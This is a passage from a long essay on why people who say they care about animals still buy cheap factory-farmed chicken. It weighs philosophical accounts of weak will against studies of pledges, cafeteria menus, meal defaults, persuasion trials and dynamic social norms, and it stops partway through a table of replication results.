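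None of these polls compares people's beliefs about humane use with what they buy, so they can't show how many conscientious omnivores there are. The supply figures do show that most meat eaters who hold this view can't be following it consistently. The view is consistent in principle, but most of their purchases conflict with it. A narrower version of the original argument therefore applies to them: it is wrong to make chickens suffer without need, the £4 chicken suffered, Helen didn't need it, and she bought it. She can't answer this version by saying that killing is acceptable. She could say that she didn't know how the bird had lived, in which case she made a factual mistake and her values may be consistent.

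### Telling a real holder of the view from someone who adopts it when challenged

Suppose a vegetarian guest criticizes Helen's roast, and she replies that there is nothing wrong with eating an animal that has had a decent life. She may have believed this for years, or she may have adopted the view because she felt accused. Either way, she would probably give a Gallup pollster the same answer.

A person who really holds the humane-use view should think some meat is unacceptable, and should be able to say roughly which. Before Helen orders anything, her assistant could ask how a chicken would have to live for her to feel comfortable eating it. She might say it should go outdoors and be able to walk without pain. The assistant could then tell her which chickens in the shop meet that standard and what they cost.

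If she is surprised and changes her order, she probably held the view and was mistaken about the £4 chicken. If she keeps buying it but regrets doing so, she may still hold the view but lack money or willpower. If she lowers the standard until the £4 chicken passes, or says that they are only chickens after all, the view probably had little to do with why she bought it. One such conversation wouldn't be conclusive, because people sometimes revise a standard for good reasons, such as learning that chickens don't much like going outdoors in the rain.

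The evidence would be stronger if she followed the view when it was inconvenient and nobody was criticizing her, for example by ordering the vegetable curry in a restaurant where the staff can't say where the chicken comes from.

Other tests are less useful. In the YouGov poll, 32% of people said they would not eat meat if they had to raise and slaughter the animals themselves, but someone can think slaughter is acceptable and be too squeamish to do it, just as most people approve of surgery but could not perform it. Helen's refusal to eat a well-kept dog would not prove much either. Only 18% of Americans think it acceptable to eat dogs, and Helen might believe that people owe special loyalty to animals they keep as companions. She would have to add that principle to the humane-use view, because the humane-use view alone would allow her to eat a dog that had a good life and a quick death.

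## Weak will and the wish to want less meat

Helen might learn that the £4 chicken falls short of her own standard for a decent life and still buy another the following Saturday. If she thinks each time that she is doing wrong, neither ignorance about farms nor a belief that excuses her explains the purchase. She is acting against her own judgment of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. On this account, her judgment shows what she really values, even though she often fails to act on it.

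### Acting against one's own judgment

Akrasia is narrower than the meat paradox, because someone can care about chickens and eat them without asking whether she should. Aaltola uses the term "omnivore's akrasia" for people who believe that nobody should harm or kill animals for minor reasons, conclude that many or all animal products are indefensible, and keep eating those products even though they have alternatives. They act against their own reasoning, whereas a person in the meat paradox may only be acting against a feeling, such as a fondness for animals. Helen could hate what happens on farms and still never conclude that she shouldn't buy the chicken.

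Few people seem to draw that conclusion about meat in general. Since 86% of Americans told YouGov that eating chicken is morally acceptable, at most 14% could be akratic every time they eat it, and some of that 14% presumably don't eat it. Akrasia about factory-farmed meat could be much more common, since 65% of British adults find factory farming unacceptable. But some of those adults may think that the government should fix the farms and that shoppers do nothing wrong in the meantime.

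Plato and Aristotle explained akrasia, or weakness of will, differently. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates blames bad measurement. A pleasure close at hand looks larger than it is, so people misjudge what is best when they choose and regret it later. Aaltola extends this idea to meat, where a shopper who thinks only about taste and price leaves the animal's pain out of the calculation. Aristotle's akratic person knows what he should do and never comes to believe that he ought to give in, but appetite or emotion overpowers him, much as if he were drunk.

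Reminding Helen of the bird while she shops should help if Plato is right about her. On Aristotle's view, she already knows what she needs to know, and a reminder may only make her feel worse. The photographs of animals on the university cafeteria's menus had only a small effect, which is slight evidence for Aristotle's view, although they didn't show how the animals had suffered.

### Wanting not to want chicken

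*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) describes inner conflict in terms of desires alone. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as Helen's craving for roast chicken or her desire to leave the chicken on the shelf. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as her wish not to crave chicken.

Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for desires that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, yet want never to act on the craving. Similarly, Helen could be glad that the smell of roast chicken still makes her hungry, and want only to keep that hunger from determining what she buys.

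Frankfurt compared three drug addicts, whose attitudes match those of three shoppers who buy the same meat. The unwilling shopper wants to act on her concern for the bird, but every week she acts on her craving instead. The willing shopper is happy with her craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel both desires but doesn't care which one she acts on. Frankfurt says the unwilling addict identifies with one desire and makes it "more truly his own", which is why he can say the other moves him against his will.

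Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". Suppose Helen wants chicken, wishes she didn't, and wishes she could stop wishing that. If higher desires had more authority, the third would win, but a fourth could then overrule it. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and said that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to one desire. Watson called that arbitrary and added that if the commitment gives a desire its authority, higher-order desires are unnecessary.

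Watson preferred to distinguish what people desire from what they value. A person's values are the principles and aims that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. She may desire something she doesn't value at all, or desire it more strongly than she values it. The second case fits Helen better, since she presumably sees some value in a roast with her family. On Watson's view, she first asks whether buying the chicken is worth what the bird goes through. If she judges that it isn't, she has a reason to want not to act on her craving.

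Helen's feelings of guilt don't settle what she values, either. Watson describes a man whose upbringing left him with an aversion to divorce, although he no longer sees any reason to stay married. Helen's guilt about chicken could likewise come from an upbringing whose values she no longer shares. Watson also thought that a desire can temporarily affect a person's judgment, so while Helen is hungry she may sincerely say there is nothing wrong with a cheap roast. Her assistant should therefore ask her after she has eaten, and ask for her reasons.

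Frankfurt later conceded that his account of commitment had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, but he denied that it was arbitrary. He compared it to checking a sum. Someone who has found no discrepancy could keep checking forever, but she has a good reason to stop because she expects every further check to give the same result. Similarly, Helen could stop examining her desires once she finds no more conflict or doubt. Her decision makes one desire fully her own, and the rejected desire becomes an "outlaw" that she may still feel.

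People who change their minds about meat within a month of watching a documentary may not reach the same answer each time they reconsider. In the lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) points out that such decisions can also be circular. Helen might decide that sparing the bird matters more than pleasing her family, that pleasing her family matters more than saving £7, and that saving £7 matters more than sparing the bird. If the losing desire drops out after each comparison, the winner depends on which pair she compares first. An assistant that asked her to compare them two at a time could unintentionally determine the answer.

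In 1992 Frankfurt proposed that identification ends in satisfaction, a state in which a person has no inclination to change her psychological condition. This stops the regress because satisfaction is not a further desire. But a shopper who has learned never to think about chickens may be satisfied too. Peeters also cites the philosopher David Velleman, who thinks that identification is often a defensive fantasy in which people mistake an ideal image of themselves for who they are. Helen slips up fifty times a year, but she may still like to see these as the lapses of an animal lover.

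Watson seems to have the stronger argument. Helen's wish not to want chicken is good evidence of her values if she can connect it to reasons she accepts when she is calm, and much weaker evidence if she can't.

### When the disowned desire has better reasons behind it

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly doubts that a person's considered judgment deserves this much trust. The blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes her claim that a person is sometimes "more rational for acting against her better judgment". *acting rationally* (2019) summarizes one of her examples, in which Emily, a doctoral student, believes she should finish her degree but grows more and more dissatisfied and quits without having decided that she should. If the degree was wrong for her and her dissatisfaction was a response to that, quitting was more rational than following her judgment.

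Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call it inverse akrasia when someone acts against their own judgment and does something better than what they thought best. Llobera (2017) notes in *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona* that their best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and finds that he can't.

Something similar could happen with animals. Suppose Helen's father grew up on a farm and thinks it foolish to feel sorry for a hen. He is sure he should kill one that has stopped laying, but he puts it off every week. If a hen's life matters, his reluctance responds to a better reason than his judgment does, and an assistant that helped him overcome his "weakness" would do harm. Or suppose Helen's brother thinks he should give up meat altogether, but he lives on toast and is making himself ill. The bacon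 he eats once a month might be a response to something his principles leave out.

Some philosophers conclude from such cases that conduct can reveal what people truly care about, whether or not they endorse it. On this view, the father's soft heart would be his real attitude. By the same reasoning, Helen's choice of cheap chickens might express hers. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues against talking this way and recommends giving up the idea of a real self.

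Applying Arpaly's idea requires an opinion about which reasons are better. The assistant can find out that Helen disowns her craving and that her father disowns his pity, but it can't tell which of them is wrong to do so without deciding how much chickens matter.

### How many people mean to eat less meat, and do

Surveys usually ask whether people intend to eat less meat, not whether they think it is right, so the results include people who want to cut down for their health or the climate. *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* (Seffen, König and Dohle, 2026) cites a study in which about 12% of Germans and Austrians said they intended to eat less meat. *Is Eating Less Meat Possible?* (Szczebyło, Halicka and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 317 Polish city dwellers aged 25 to 40, of whom 41% had never considered eating less meat. Intending to cut down therefore seems much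 rarer than objecting to how farms treat animals.

Across many kinds of behavior, people carry out only about half of their intentions, according to research that Seffen and colleagues cite. With food, they often fail to do what they said they would three hours earlier.

Seffen and colleagues recruited 156 German students who ate meat at least four times a week and wanted to eat less. On a seven-point scale, they rated animal welfare and the environment at about 5 as motives, and health at about 4. All the students kept a diary. They ate as usual for a week and then spent three weeks trying to cut down, during which three of the four groups also received a daily tip, such as choosing a restaurant with good vegetarian dishes.

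The share of main meals without meat rose from 59% to 72%. It rose somewhat more among students who received tips, but the total amount of meat eaten fell by about as much among those who received none. All four groups were still eating less meat a month later, when they kept diaries for another week. Apparently many people who want to cut down can do so when asked to and when they write down what they eat, which suggests that inattention may be as much of a problem as craving. However, the students kept diaries only in weeks when they knew researchers would read them, and 24 of the 156 made no entries in the final week.

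Marty, Biehlmann and colleagues (2025), in *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, had 366 French students pledge that for a month they would give up meat or limit it to three or six times a week. They randomly assigned about half to start in February and the rest to wait until June. In January, the students ate an average of about 114 grams of meat a day.

| Group | Change by February | Change by May |
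|---|---|---|
| Pledge in February | −67 g a day | −50 g a day |
| Waiting until June | −33 g a day | −47 g a day |

By May the two groups reported eating almost the same amount of meat, so the pledge itself had no detectable lasting effect. But both groups reported eating over 40% less meat than in January, even though one hadn't started the challenge. Marty and colleagues suggest that signing up was enough to make people cut down.

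The students may also have been reporting less of what they ate. By May, the calories they reported had fallen by nearly a fifth or more in both groups, much more than a 50-gram drop in meat could explain. If they left out a fifth of everything on the long food questionnaire, that alone would account for almost half of the apparent fall in meat.

Practical help can have a larger effect. In *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)*, researchers gave some volunteers free meat substitutes for four weeks, along with recipes and information. These volunteers had been eating about 130 grams of meat a day. At the end of the four weeks, they ate 63 grams a day less than a control group, and a month later they ate 39 grams less. Someone who eats less meat as soon as she has an easy alternative may never have been weak-willed. But all three trials relied on volunteers, so we can't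 infer from them how many of the 12% would succeed by themselves.

### People who go back to meat

Many people give up meat but don't keep it up. In 2014 Faunalytics surveyed more than 11,000 American adults about their current and past diets. About 2% were vegetarian or vegan, and 10% had been in the past. So roughly five in six of those who had ever given up meat had gone back to it. About a third of the former vegetarians and vegans had lasted three months or less, and more than half less than a year.

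The five-in-six figure is not the chance that a new vegetarian will give up. The survey relied on memory and questioned people only once, so it counted someone who tried the diet for two weeks decades ago the same as someone who stopped after twenty years. Some current vegetarians will also go back to eating meat. Mistaken answers from lifelong meat eaters can inflate the numbers of both former and current vegetarians.

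Returning to meat is not always weakness of will. Some people change their minds, and others gave up meat for their health and never thought it wrong to eat animals. But 37% of the former vegetarians and vegans in the survey said they were interested in trying again. That is nearly 4% of all adults, or almost twice as many as were vegetarian or vegan at the time. They are probably the survey's best candidates for weakness of will, although being interested in a diet is much weaker than judging that one ought to follow it.

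### Paying to remove the temptation

Someone who wants to resist a desire but doubts that she can may restrict her own future choices. Helen, for example, could give a friend £50 and agree that the friend keeps it if Helen buys a factory-farmed chicken before Christmas. Such self-binding is unusually good evidence of her higher-order desire, because it is an action rather than a statement and she could lose money by it. A shopper content with her craving has no reason to do it. Economists often explain self-binding by hyperbolic discounting, in which the pull of a pleasure rises steeply as it gets close.

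Pledges are a much weaker form of self-binding, because there is usually no penalty for breaking one. The French students received vouchers for filling in questionnaires, whether or not they kept their pledges. Those who pledged to eat no meat had been eating it only 3.6 times a week on average, so they were giving up less than it sounds. Someone who skips meat on Monday can easily eat more of it on Tuesday. A meat-free menu at work would remove an option, but Helen might support it mainly to change what her colleagues eat, or because she brings her own lunch.

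People don't seem to like the stricter forms of self-binding. In earlier studies that Seffen and colleagues describe, participants took a rather negative view of punishing themselves for missing a goal and preferred to choose situations that make eating less meat easier. Picking a restaurant with many vegetarian dishes is a mild form of self-binding that requires little sacrifice and usually leaves meat on the menu. There seems to be hardly any research on whether people would pay to make it harder for themselves to get meat.

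Helen's weekly shop already gives her an easy way to avoid temptation. If the smell of a roast weakens her resolve, she can buy lentils on Saturday, when nothing is roasting, and there will be no chicken in the house on Sunday. According to Seffen and colleagues, people who are trying to cut down report particular trouble when they eat out, eat with others or have a strong craving. A burger on the way home from the pub fits that description better than a chicken bought a day in advance. Helen may instead be giving in to her family or to habit, or she may want to give up chicken less than she thinks.

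If self-binding is rare, that is only weak evidence against a widespread and strong desire to stop eating meat. Suppose the assistant offers a free setting that leaves chicken off the order unless Helen asks for it two days ahead, and that 30% of shoppers who really want to stop buying chicken would accept, compared with 2% of other shoppers. If the assistant starts with a 50% probability that Helen wants to stop, her acceptance should raise it to about 94% (0.30 / 0.32), while her refusal should lower it only to about 42% (0.70 / 1.68).

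Refusal is weak evidence of insincerity because even a sincere person can have reasons to refuse. She may be overconfident about next week, worry about unexpected guests, or want to resist meat by her own effort rather than rely on software.

The same problem affects estimates for a whole population. If 5% of all shoppers accepted, the rates above would imply that about 11% really want to stop. If only 10% of those who really want to stop would accept, rather than 30%, the same 5% would imply that about 38% of shoppers want to. Researchers would have to learn why people refuse before they could tell which estimate is closer.

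Helen might also accept the setting and then try to cancel it on a Friday night. The assistant would then have evidence of both desires and would need to know which one she wants it to obey. Her answer would be a meta-preference, a preference about which of her preferences should count, and she may have to state it beforehand.

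## Taste, habit, price and convenience

Helen's purchase may have very little to do with her attitude toward chickens. The explanations based on dissonance, humane use and weak will all tie it to some such attitude, which she suppresses, follows or fails to act on. But she also likes the taste, the bird costs £4, it sits at the front of the chiller, and she bought one last week. If those facts are enough to explain why she bought it, the purchase is poor evidence of any judgment about animals.

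### Taste

Helen's taste for meat is a real preference, but it concerns her own experience. She can love roast chicken without thinking that a chicken's pain is unimportant, just as someone can love cheap clothes without thinking that garment workers are unimportant. So "nice" may be an honest reason for her to eat meat without showing how much the chicken's welfare matters to her.

Offering a meat eater a substitute that tastes the same is one way to find out what she is attached to. If she takes it, she wanted the flavor, and the animal was only a means of getting it. In a 2020 choice experiment by the economists Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk, Americans chose between beef and three substitutes at various prices. At equal prices, 72% of those who chose any of the products chose beef. But they were choosing from descriptions, so the result reflects how they expected the substitutes to taste, along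 with anything else they disliked about the idea of eating them.

A blind tasting removes the label, which can itself affect flavor. Anderson and Barrett found that meat tasted worse to people who were told it came from a factory farm, and a "plant-based" label could plausibly spoil the taste too. Even a perfect copy would not satisfy everyone, judging by the answers to YouGov's question about substitutes that match meat.

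### Habit

A habit forms when someone repeats an action in the same setting until the setting prompts the action. It can then outlast the goal that started it. In 2011 the psychologists David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema didn't like the stale popcorn but ate about as much of it as of the fresh. In a meeting room, without the usual cues, they ate less stale popcorn than fresh.

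Nobody seems to have run an equally neat experiment with meat. *Reducing meat consumption through default nudging* (Ardesch, Klaperski-van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which half and a third of participants, respectively, failed to act on an intention to eat less meat. In one of them, taste and cooking habits mattered more than the intention. Habit could explain these failures, but so could weak will or an intention that was never very serious.

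Habit can weaken the evidence from Helen's receipts. Three years of weekly shopping produces about 150 of them, but if she chose the £4 chicken in the first week and has bought it out of habit ever since, they are closer to one observation. She may have made that choice before she saw the documentary.

### Price

People buy less meat when it costs more, as they do with most foods. Helen's response to price shows how she weighs chicken against everything else she could buy, which depends on her income as well as her concern for the animals. Two shoppers who care equally about chickens will buy different birds if £7 is a trivial sum for one and the money for a child's school lunches for the other.

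Pricing vegetarian food the same as meat is not enough to make people give up meat. In the Dutch university cafeteria that Ardesch and colleagues studied, meat and vegetarian items cost about the same, and 604 of the 1,245 items sold (49%) contained meat before the researchers changed anything. In two Cambridge colleges, as vegetarian meals became cheaper relative to meat, their sales rose in one college and fell in the other. The fall may have come from something else that varied with price, such as how good the dishes were.

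### Changing what the cafeteria serves

The Cambridge data come from the best-known study of convenience, *Impact of increasing vegetarian availability on meal selection and sales in cafeterias* (Garnett, Balmford and colleagues, 2019). The researchers analyzed 94,644 hot meals that three colleges sold in 2017. Two of the colleges already varied how many vegetarian options they offered, so the researchers compared days. At the third, they ran an experiment over 44 lunchtimes, and the kitchen alternated every two weeks between one vegetarian option and two. They estimated the effect of increasing vegetarian dishes from one in four options to two in four, adjusting for factors such as the day of the week and the price difference.

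| College | Type of data | Vegetarian share of sales, 1 option in 4 | Vegetarian share of sales, 2 options in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Observational | 24.1% | 39.0% |
| B | Observational | 18.4% | 32.9% |
| C | Experiment | 19.1% | 26.9% |

The study may underestimate the effect in College C because the till recorded some vegetarian meals as meat. The researchers used university cards to follow individual diners. In all three colleges, the quarter of diners who had previously bought the fewest vegetarian meals responded most strongly.

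Some meat eaters might have eaten elsewhere. Total sales did not change detectably in Colleges A and C, but in College B they fell from about 138 meals per mealtime to 128. Judging by the percentages, vegetarian meals there still rose from roughly 25 to 42, so most of the change came from people eating something different. Diners might also have made up for a vegetarian lunch by eating meat at dinner. In College C, they bought about as many vegetarian dinners in weeks with two vegetarian lunch options as in other weeks, but nobody knows what they ate outside the cafeteria.

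Garnett and colleagues point out that if diners had fixed preferences for meat or vegetarian food, changing the menu would not affect sales, and if they chose at random, sales would match the menu exactly. With random choice, doubling the vegetarian options from a quarter to half of the menu would raise the vegetarian share of sales by 25 percentage points. The actual increases were 8 to 15 points, about a third to three fifths of that.

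The diners who switched may still have had preferences. A student may love mushroom risotto, like chicken curry and dislike lentil bake. If lentil bake is the only vegetarian dish, she has the curry, and when the kitchen adds risotto, she has that. Her preferences among dishes are quite strong, but whether a dish contains an animal has little influence on her either way. However, even when half of the options were vegetarian, between 61% and 73% of the meals sold contained meat or fish.

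The finding has held up outside universities. *The effect of increasing availability of vegetarian meals on their sales* (Becker, Garnett and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in six English workplace cafeterias, some of which served assembly-line workers. Each cafeteria replaced one meat or fish dish with a vegetarian one, starting in a randomly chosen week. Across 26,170 meals, the odds that a customer bought a vegetarian meal rose by 41% (95% confidence interval 28% to 55%). In a cafeteria where 20% of meals were vegetarian, the share would rise to about 26%. Similar cafeterias that made no change showed no such rise.

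Only six of the 60 cafeterias that the researchers invited took part, and they may have been unusually willing. But nobody told the customers about the trial, and revenue did not fall detectably. In interviews afterward, one customer said that he nearly had the vegetable dish but chose chicken because he needed the protein for heavy lifting at work. He had evidently thought about his choice, so some diners do have a reason for what they choose, even if it is not about animals.

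The placement of dishes can also affect what people choose. In a further study of 105,143 meal choices, *Order of meals at the counter and distance between options* (2020), Garnett and colleagues found that putting vegetarian dishes first on the counter consistently raised their sales when the options were more than 1.5 meters apart.

*Meat-Free Day Reduces Greenhouse Gas Emissions but Poses Challenges for Customer Retention* (2025) identifies keeping customers on campus as the main difficulty with meat-free days. Someone who will eat a vegetarian risotto when a meat curry is also available may still go to a burger bar when there is no meat on the menu.

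### Changing the default

A default is the option people get unless they ask for another. Hansen, Schilling and Malthesen (2019), in *Nudging healthy and sustainable food choices*, tested one at three conferences in Copenhagen. They randomly divided online registrants into two groups. One group read that lunch would be a non-vegetarian buffet and that they could request a vegetarian dish by writing in a box. The other read the same text with the two kinds of food swapped.

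| Conference | People | Chose vegetarian, meat default | Chose vegetarian, vegetarian default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health services | 108 | 2% | 87% |
| Consumer behavior | 112 | 6% | 86% |
| Graduates' association | 110 | 12.5% | 89% |

Across all three conferences, 6% of people had the vegetarian lunch when meat was the default, and 87% did when the vegetarian lunch was the default. The forms were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had similar tastes. This suggests that about 6% wanted a vegetarian lunch enough to ask for one, about 13% wanted meat enough to ask for it, and the other 81% would have accepted either default. Men were more attached to meat. At the two conferences with data on gender, 63% of men stayed with the vegetarian default, compared with 95% of women.

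Hansen and colleagues list several reasons why defaults work. People may not notice the choice, they may take the default as a hint about what the organizers recommend or what other guests will eat, and accepting it is less trouble. The wording in this case added another reason, because the default was a buffet and the alternative was a dish that the kitchen would prepare specially. A guest who preferred meat may have accepted the default to avoid being a nuisance, or because they liked buffets.

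Later trials found smaller but still large effects. Zhang, Wharton and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the default meal option at university events*, ran six randomized trials with 360 people at four American universities. Making the plant-based meal the default raised the probability of choosing it by 43 percentage points. Like the Danish guests, these guests chose a future meal on a form, when they were not necessarily hungry and couldn't smell the food.

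Ardesch and colleagues tested a default on paying customers. A Dutch cafeteria took meat out of its display case, listed it on screens above the counter, and sold it to anyone who asked. Two-week sales of meat items fell from 604 to 168. Ten weeks after the change, they were down to 78, or 6% of all items sold, so the effect did not wear off. The study had no comparison cafeteria, and some customers may have started buying meat elsewhere, but total sales were higher than before the change.

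Recommending a dish seems to do much less than making it the default. According to the review *How to Effectively Encourage Sustainable Food Choices*, calling a plant-based meal the "dish of the day" had no significant effect in field experiments. This suggests that defaults work more because people avoid effort or aren't paying attention than because they take the default as a recommendation.

Zhang and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Hielkema and others in which a vegetarian default had a significant effect on people who were not trying to eat less meat, but no significant effect on people who were. Perhaps those who were trying already chose vegetarian dishes whatever the default was. In any case, defaults do not work mainly by helping people with weak wills act on a suppressed wish to be vegetarian.

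People whose choice changes with the default have no strong preference either way. The 81% accepted either buffet, so their choice doesn't show that they wanted meat or that they were vegetarians at heart. This applies only to that lunch, however. A guest who doesn't mind what he eats at a conference might mind very much if he could never eat meat again.

The same caution applies to Helen's assistant. If it puts a chicken on the draft order each week and she approves the order unchanged, her approval is mostly evidence about the assistant's settings, because she might have approved a lentil bake just as readily.

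### What happens when people try to persuade meat eaters

Changing menus is easier than changing people's minds. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined the results of randomized trials that tried to get people to eat fewer animal products. Each trial had to have an untreated control group and at least 25 people per group, or at least ten clusters if it assigned whole clusters, such as school classes. It also had to measure what people ate, not what they intended to eat, at least a day after the treatment began. The researchers excluded trials that only encouraged a switch from one animal product to another, and they analyzed trials aimed only at red and processed meat separately.

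A meta-analysis of 35 papers published by the end of 2023 covered 41 studies, 112 interventions and about 87,000 people. Most of the studies used persuasion, such as leaflets, documentaries and lectures. On average, the interventions reduced meat consumption by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). If the number of meat meals people eat in a week has a standard deviation of four, that is about one fewer every three or four weeks. After a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Appeals to animal welfare had an average effect of 0.03, also indistinguishable from zero.

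Earlier reviews were much more optimistic, largely because they counted intentions. Green and colleagues looked at the ten largest effects in one previous meta-analysis. Nine were effects on attitudes or intentions, and the tenth came from a non-randomized study. When they added 22 studies that narrowly missed their inclusion criteria, the average effect rose from 0.07 to 0.20. Even the stricter trials often relied on people's reports of what they had eaten, and people who have just watched a film about slaughterhouses may understate how much meat they ate.

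Trials that targeted only red and processed meat had a larger average effect (0.25), but they did not measure whether people ate more chicken instead. Since a chicken provides far less meat than a cow, that substitution could greatly increase the number of animals that suffer.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked outside experts to evaluate the meta-analysis, and *Can we do useful meta analysis* summarizes their objections. Other researchers could not fully reproduce the search for studies, and when a paper reported only that an effect was not significant, Green and colleagues entered the effect as 0.01. Green replied that the literature contains tens of thousands of papers and that judgment calls were unavoidable. The criticisms are fair, but fixing these problems seems unlikely to turn 0.07 into a large effect.

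The results provide little evidence about menus and defaults, because only two such studies qualified. The Copenhagen trials didn't qualify because they measured the choice immediately, and the 2026 workplace trial, with six cafeterias, would have had too few clusters. So comparing the small effects of persuasion with the large effects of menus partly means comparing what people eat days later with what they pick on the spot. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption*, a summary of the meta-analysis, notes that hardly anyone has checked whether people given a vegetarian default eat more meat at the next meal.

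Persuasion might fail because people have heard the arguments and still want meat. It might also fail because people who agree with a leaflet aren't thinking about it when they shop days later. The trials can't distinguish between these explanations, but both count against the expectation that telling meat eaters about farms would be enough to change what they eat.

### Whether small costs measure how much people care

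An economist might object that this excuses Helen too easily, because the usual measure of how much someone cares about something is what she will give up for it. If a guest won't write one word in a box to spare an animal, then by that measure she cares less about animals than about avoiding that small effort, and calling the obstacle "convenience" only obscures how little she cares.

But 87% of guests in the other group wouldn't write one word to get meat, so by the same reasoning their desire for meat must be tiny too. Let *d* be how much more a guest would like the meat lunch than the vegetarian one, all things considered, and let *c* be the bother of opting out. She opts out of a vegetarian default only if *d* is greater than *c*, and out of a meat default only if *d* is less than −*c*. Guests who would accept either default therefore have a *d* between −*c* and *c*, which is close to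 zero.

But *d* measures only the difference between the two weights. It is 1 whether a guest gives the pleasure of meat a weight of 3 and the animal a weight of 2, or gives them weights of 50 and 49. Someone whose choice changes with a small difference in price or convenience may therefore care little about either side, or care a lot about both and find them nearly balanced. Many meat eaters report strong feelings on both sides, so the second possibility is realistic.

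The calculation also works only if the guest noticed the box and weighed the animal against the lunch. If she skipped to the end of the form, she made no judgment about the animal's value. A person's willingness to give something up measures her concern only when she is thinking about both what she would lose and what it would achieve.

This reply works much better for defaults than for prices. Shoppers look at prices, and Helen may well see the £11 bird, think about it and put it back. The reply also doesn't explain the low bids in Lusk and Norwood's experiment, since the participants had the sows clearly in mind.

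Inattention can also show how much someone cares. The mother of a child with a nut allergy reads the label on every packet, however tired she is, because it matters to her. Helen has walked past the welfare labels about 150 times. One missed label means nothing, but after three years it is reasonable to suspect that the chicken's life matters less to her than she told her assistant. The assistant could find out more by showing her both chickens once, with their prices and a line about how each one lived, and with neither preselected.

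## Social norms and conformity

Helen would still be choosing for a family that expects a roast, in a country where most families eat meat, even if both chickens were in front of her and neither was preselected. What other people eat, and what they would think of her if she served lentils, may explain her purchase better than her own view of chickens does.

A descriptive norm is what other people do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve of. Most British adults eat meat, which is a descriptive norm. If Helen's mother-in-law thinks a Sunday lunch without meat insults the guests, that is an injunctive norm, at least in her household. A dynamic norm is information that a behavior is becoming more common, regardless of how common it is now.

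Other people's choices can influence what someone eats by providing information. A newcomer to a cafeteria who sees a long queue for the curry may reasonably infer that the curry is good. *Normative Social Influence on Meat Consumption* (Einhorn, 2020) reviews research showing that people also copy others to belong, and that they copy groups they identify with more than they copy strangers. Injunctive norms work mainly through the wish to avoid disapproval. A dynamic norm could influence people who expect the trend to continue and want to be in the majority when it does.

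The same purchase can express different values, depending on how social norms led to it. If Helen buys cheap chicken because she takes its popularity as a sign that the birds live decently, she has made a factual mistake. If she buys it to avoid an argument, she values peace at the table.

### The cafeteria queue

Descriptive norms are hard to use to persuade people to eat less meat, because most people eat it. Telling people that only a minority is cutting down may even discourage them from doing so. *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative* (Sparkman and Walton, 2017) reports three online experiments and two field experiments that described a trend instead.

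In an online experiment, some participants read a static statement that 30% of Americans "make an effort to limit their meat consumption" (as worded by the marketing publication WARC). Others read a dynamic statement that 30% had started to make that effort in the last five years. People who read the dynamic statement were more interested in eating less meat. They expected people to eat less meat in the future and inferred that cutting down mattered to others, and both beliefs helped explain the difference. Sparkman and Walton call conforming to an expected future norm "preconformity".

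The fourth experiment took place in the lunch queue at a Stanford campus café. Diners read one of three statements in a short survey, wrote a response to it, and then ordered.

| What diners read about | Ordered a meatless lunch |
|---|---|
| People who are starting to limit how much meat they eat (dynamic) | 34% |
| People who limit how much meat they eat (static) | 17% |
| People who limit their use of social media (control) | 21% |

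The dynamic statement doubled meatless orders compared with the static one, but raised them by 13 percentage points over the control group. Diners had just written about the trend, so some may have ordered what they thought the researchers wanted. The evidence for preconformity comes from the online participants' answers, not from the café.

The fifth experiment was about laundry during a California drought. In Stanford residences, a static sign said that most residents used full loads, while a dynamic sign said that residents were changing and most now used full loads. Over three weeks, the number of loads fell by 10% with the static sign and by nearly 30% with the dynamic one, according to Stanford News' *Changing behaviors may be easier when people see norms changing* (2017).

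### Whether the effect holds

Later trials have not reliably replicated the effect on food choice. None has come close to doubling meatless orders, and most have found no detectable effect.

*Shifting norms, static behaviour* (Aldoh, Sparks and Harris, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,294 British meat eaters. Some read that 33% of British people had successfully taken steps to eat less meat and that the figure had risen every year for five years. Others read that it had stayed about the same. Half of each group also saw a line graph. Overall, the message about a rising trend did no better than the one about a stable figure at changing attitudes, interest or intentions, and a week later it had made no difference to how much meat people reported eating.

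Without a graph, readers of the dynamic message had a weaker intention to eat less meat in the coming week than readers of the static message, averaging 43.6 compared with 51.4 on a 100-point scale. With a graph, readers of the dynamic message averaged 51.4 and readers of the static one 47.9. People who read neither message averaged 47.8. The graph therefore made the dynamic message more effective, but mostly by making up for how badly the text did alone.

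The message may have had no overall effect because participants were already familiar with it. In an earlier British study by Aldoh and others, which also found no effect, more than 80% of participants already expected meat eating to decline.

Trials that measured sales are a better test of what people eat. *A dynamic social norm messaging intervention to reduce meat consumption* (Çoker, Pechey and colleagues, 2022) tested signs in the restaurants of a British retail chain. *Testing the effect of a dynamic descriptive social norm message* (Çoker, Pechey and Jebb, 2025) tested banners, posters and floor stickers in workplace cafeterias for eight weeks. The newsletter post *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, which reviews the evidence up to April 2026, describes the other trials in this table.

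| Setting | Published | Change in vegetarian or plant-based sales |
|---|---|---|
| Three American menu experiments | 2020 | +1 to +2.5 points, not always statistically significant |
| Dinner menu at an American restaurant | 2020 | −3.7 points |
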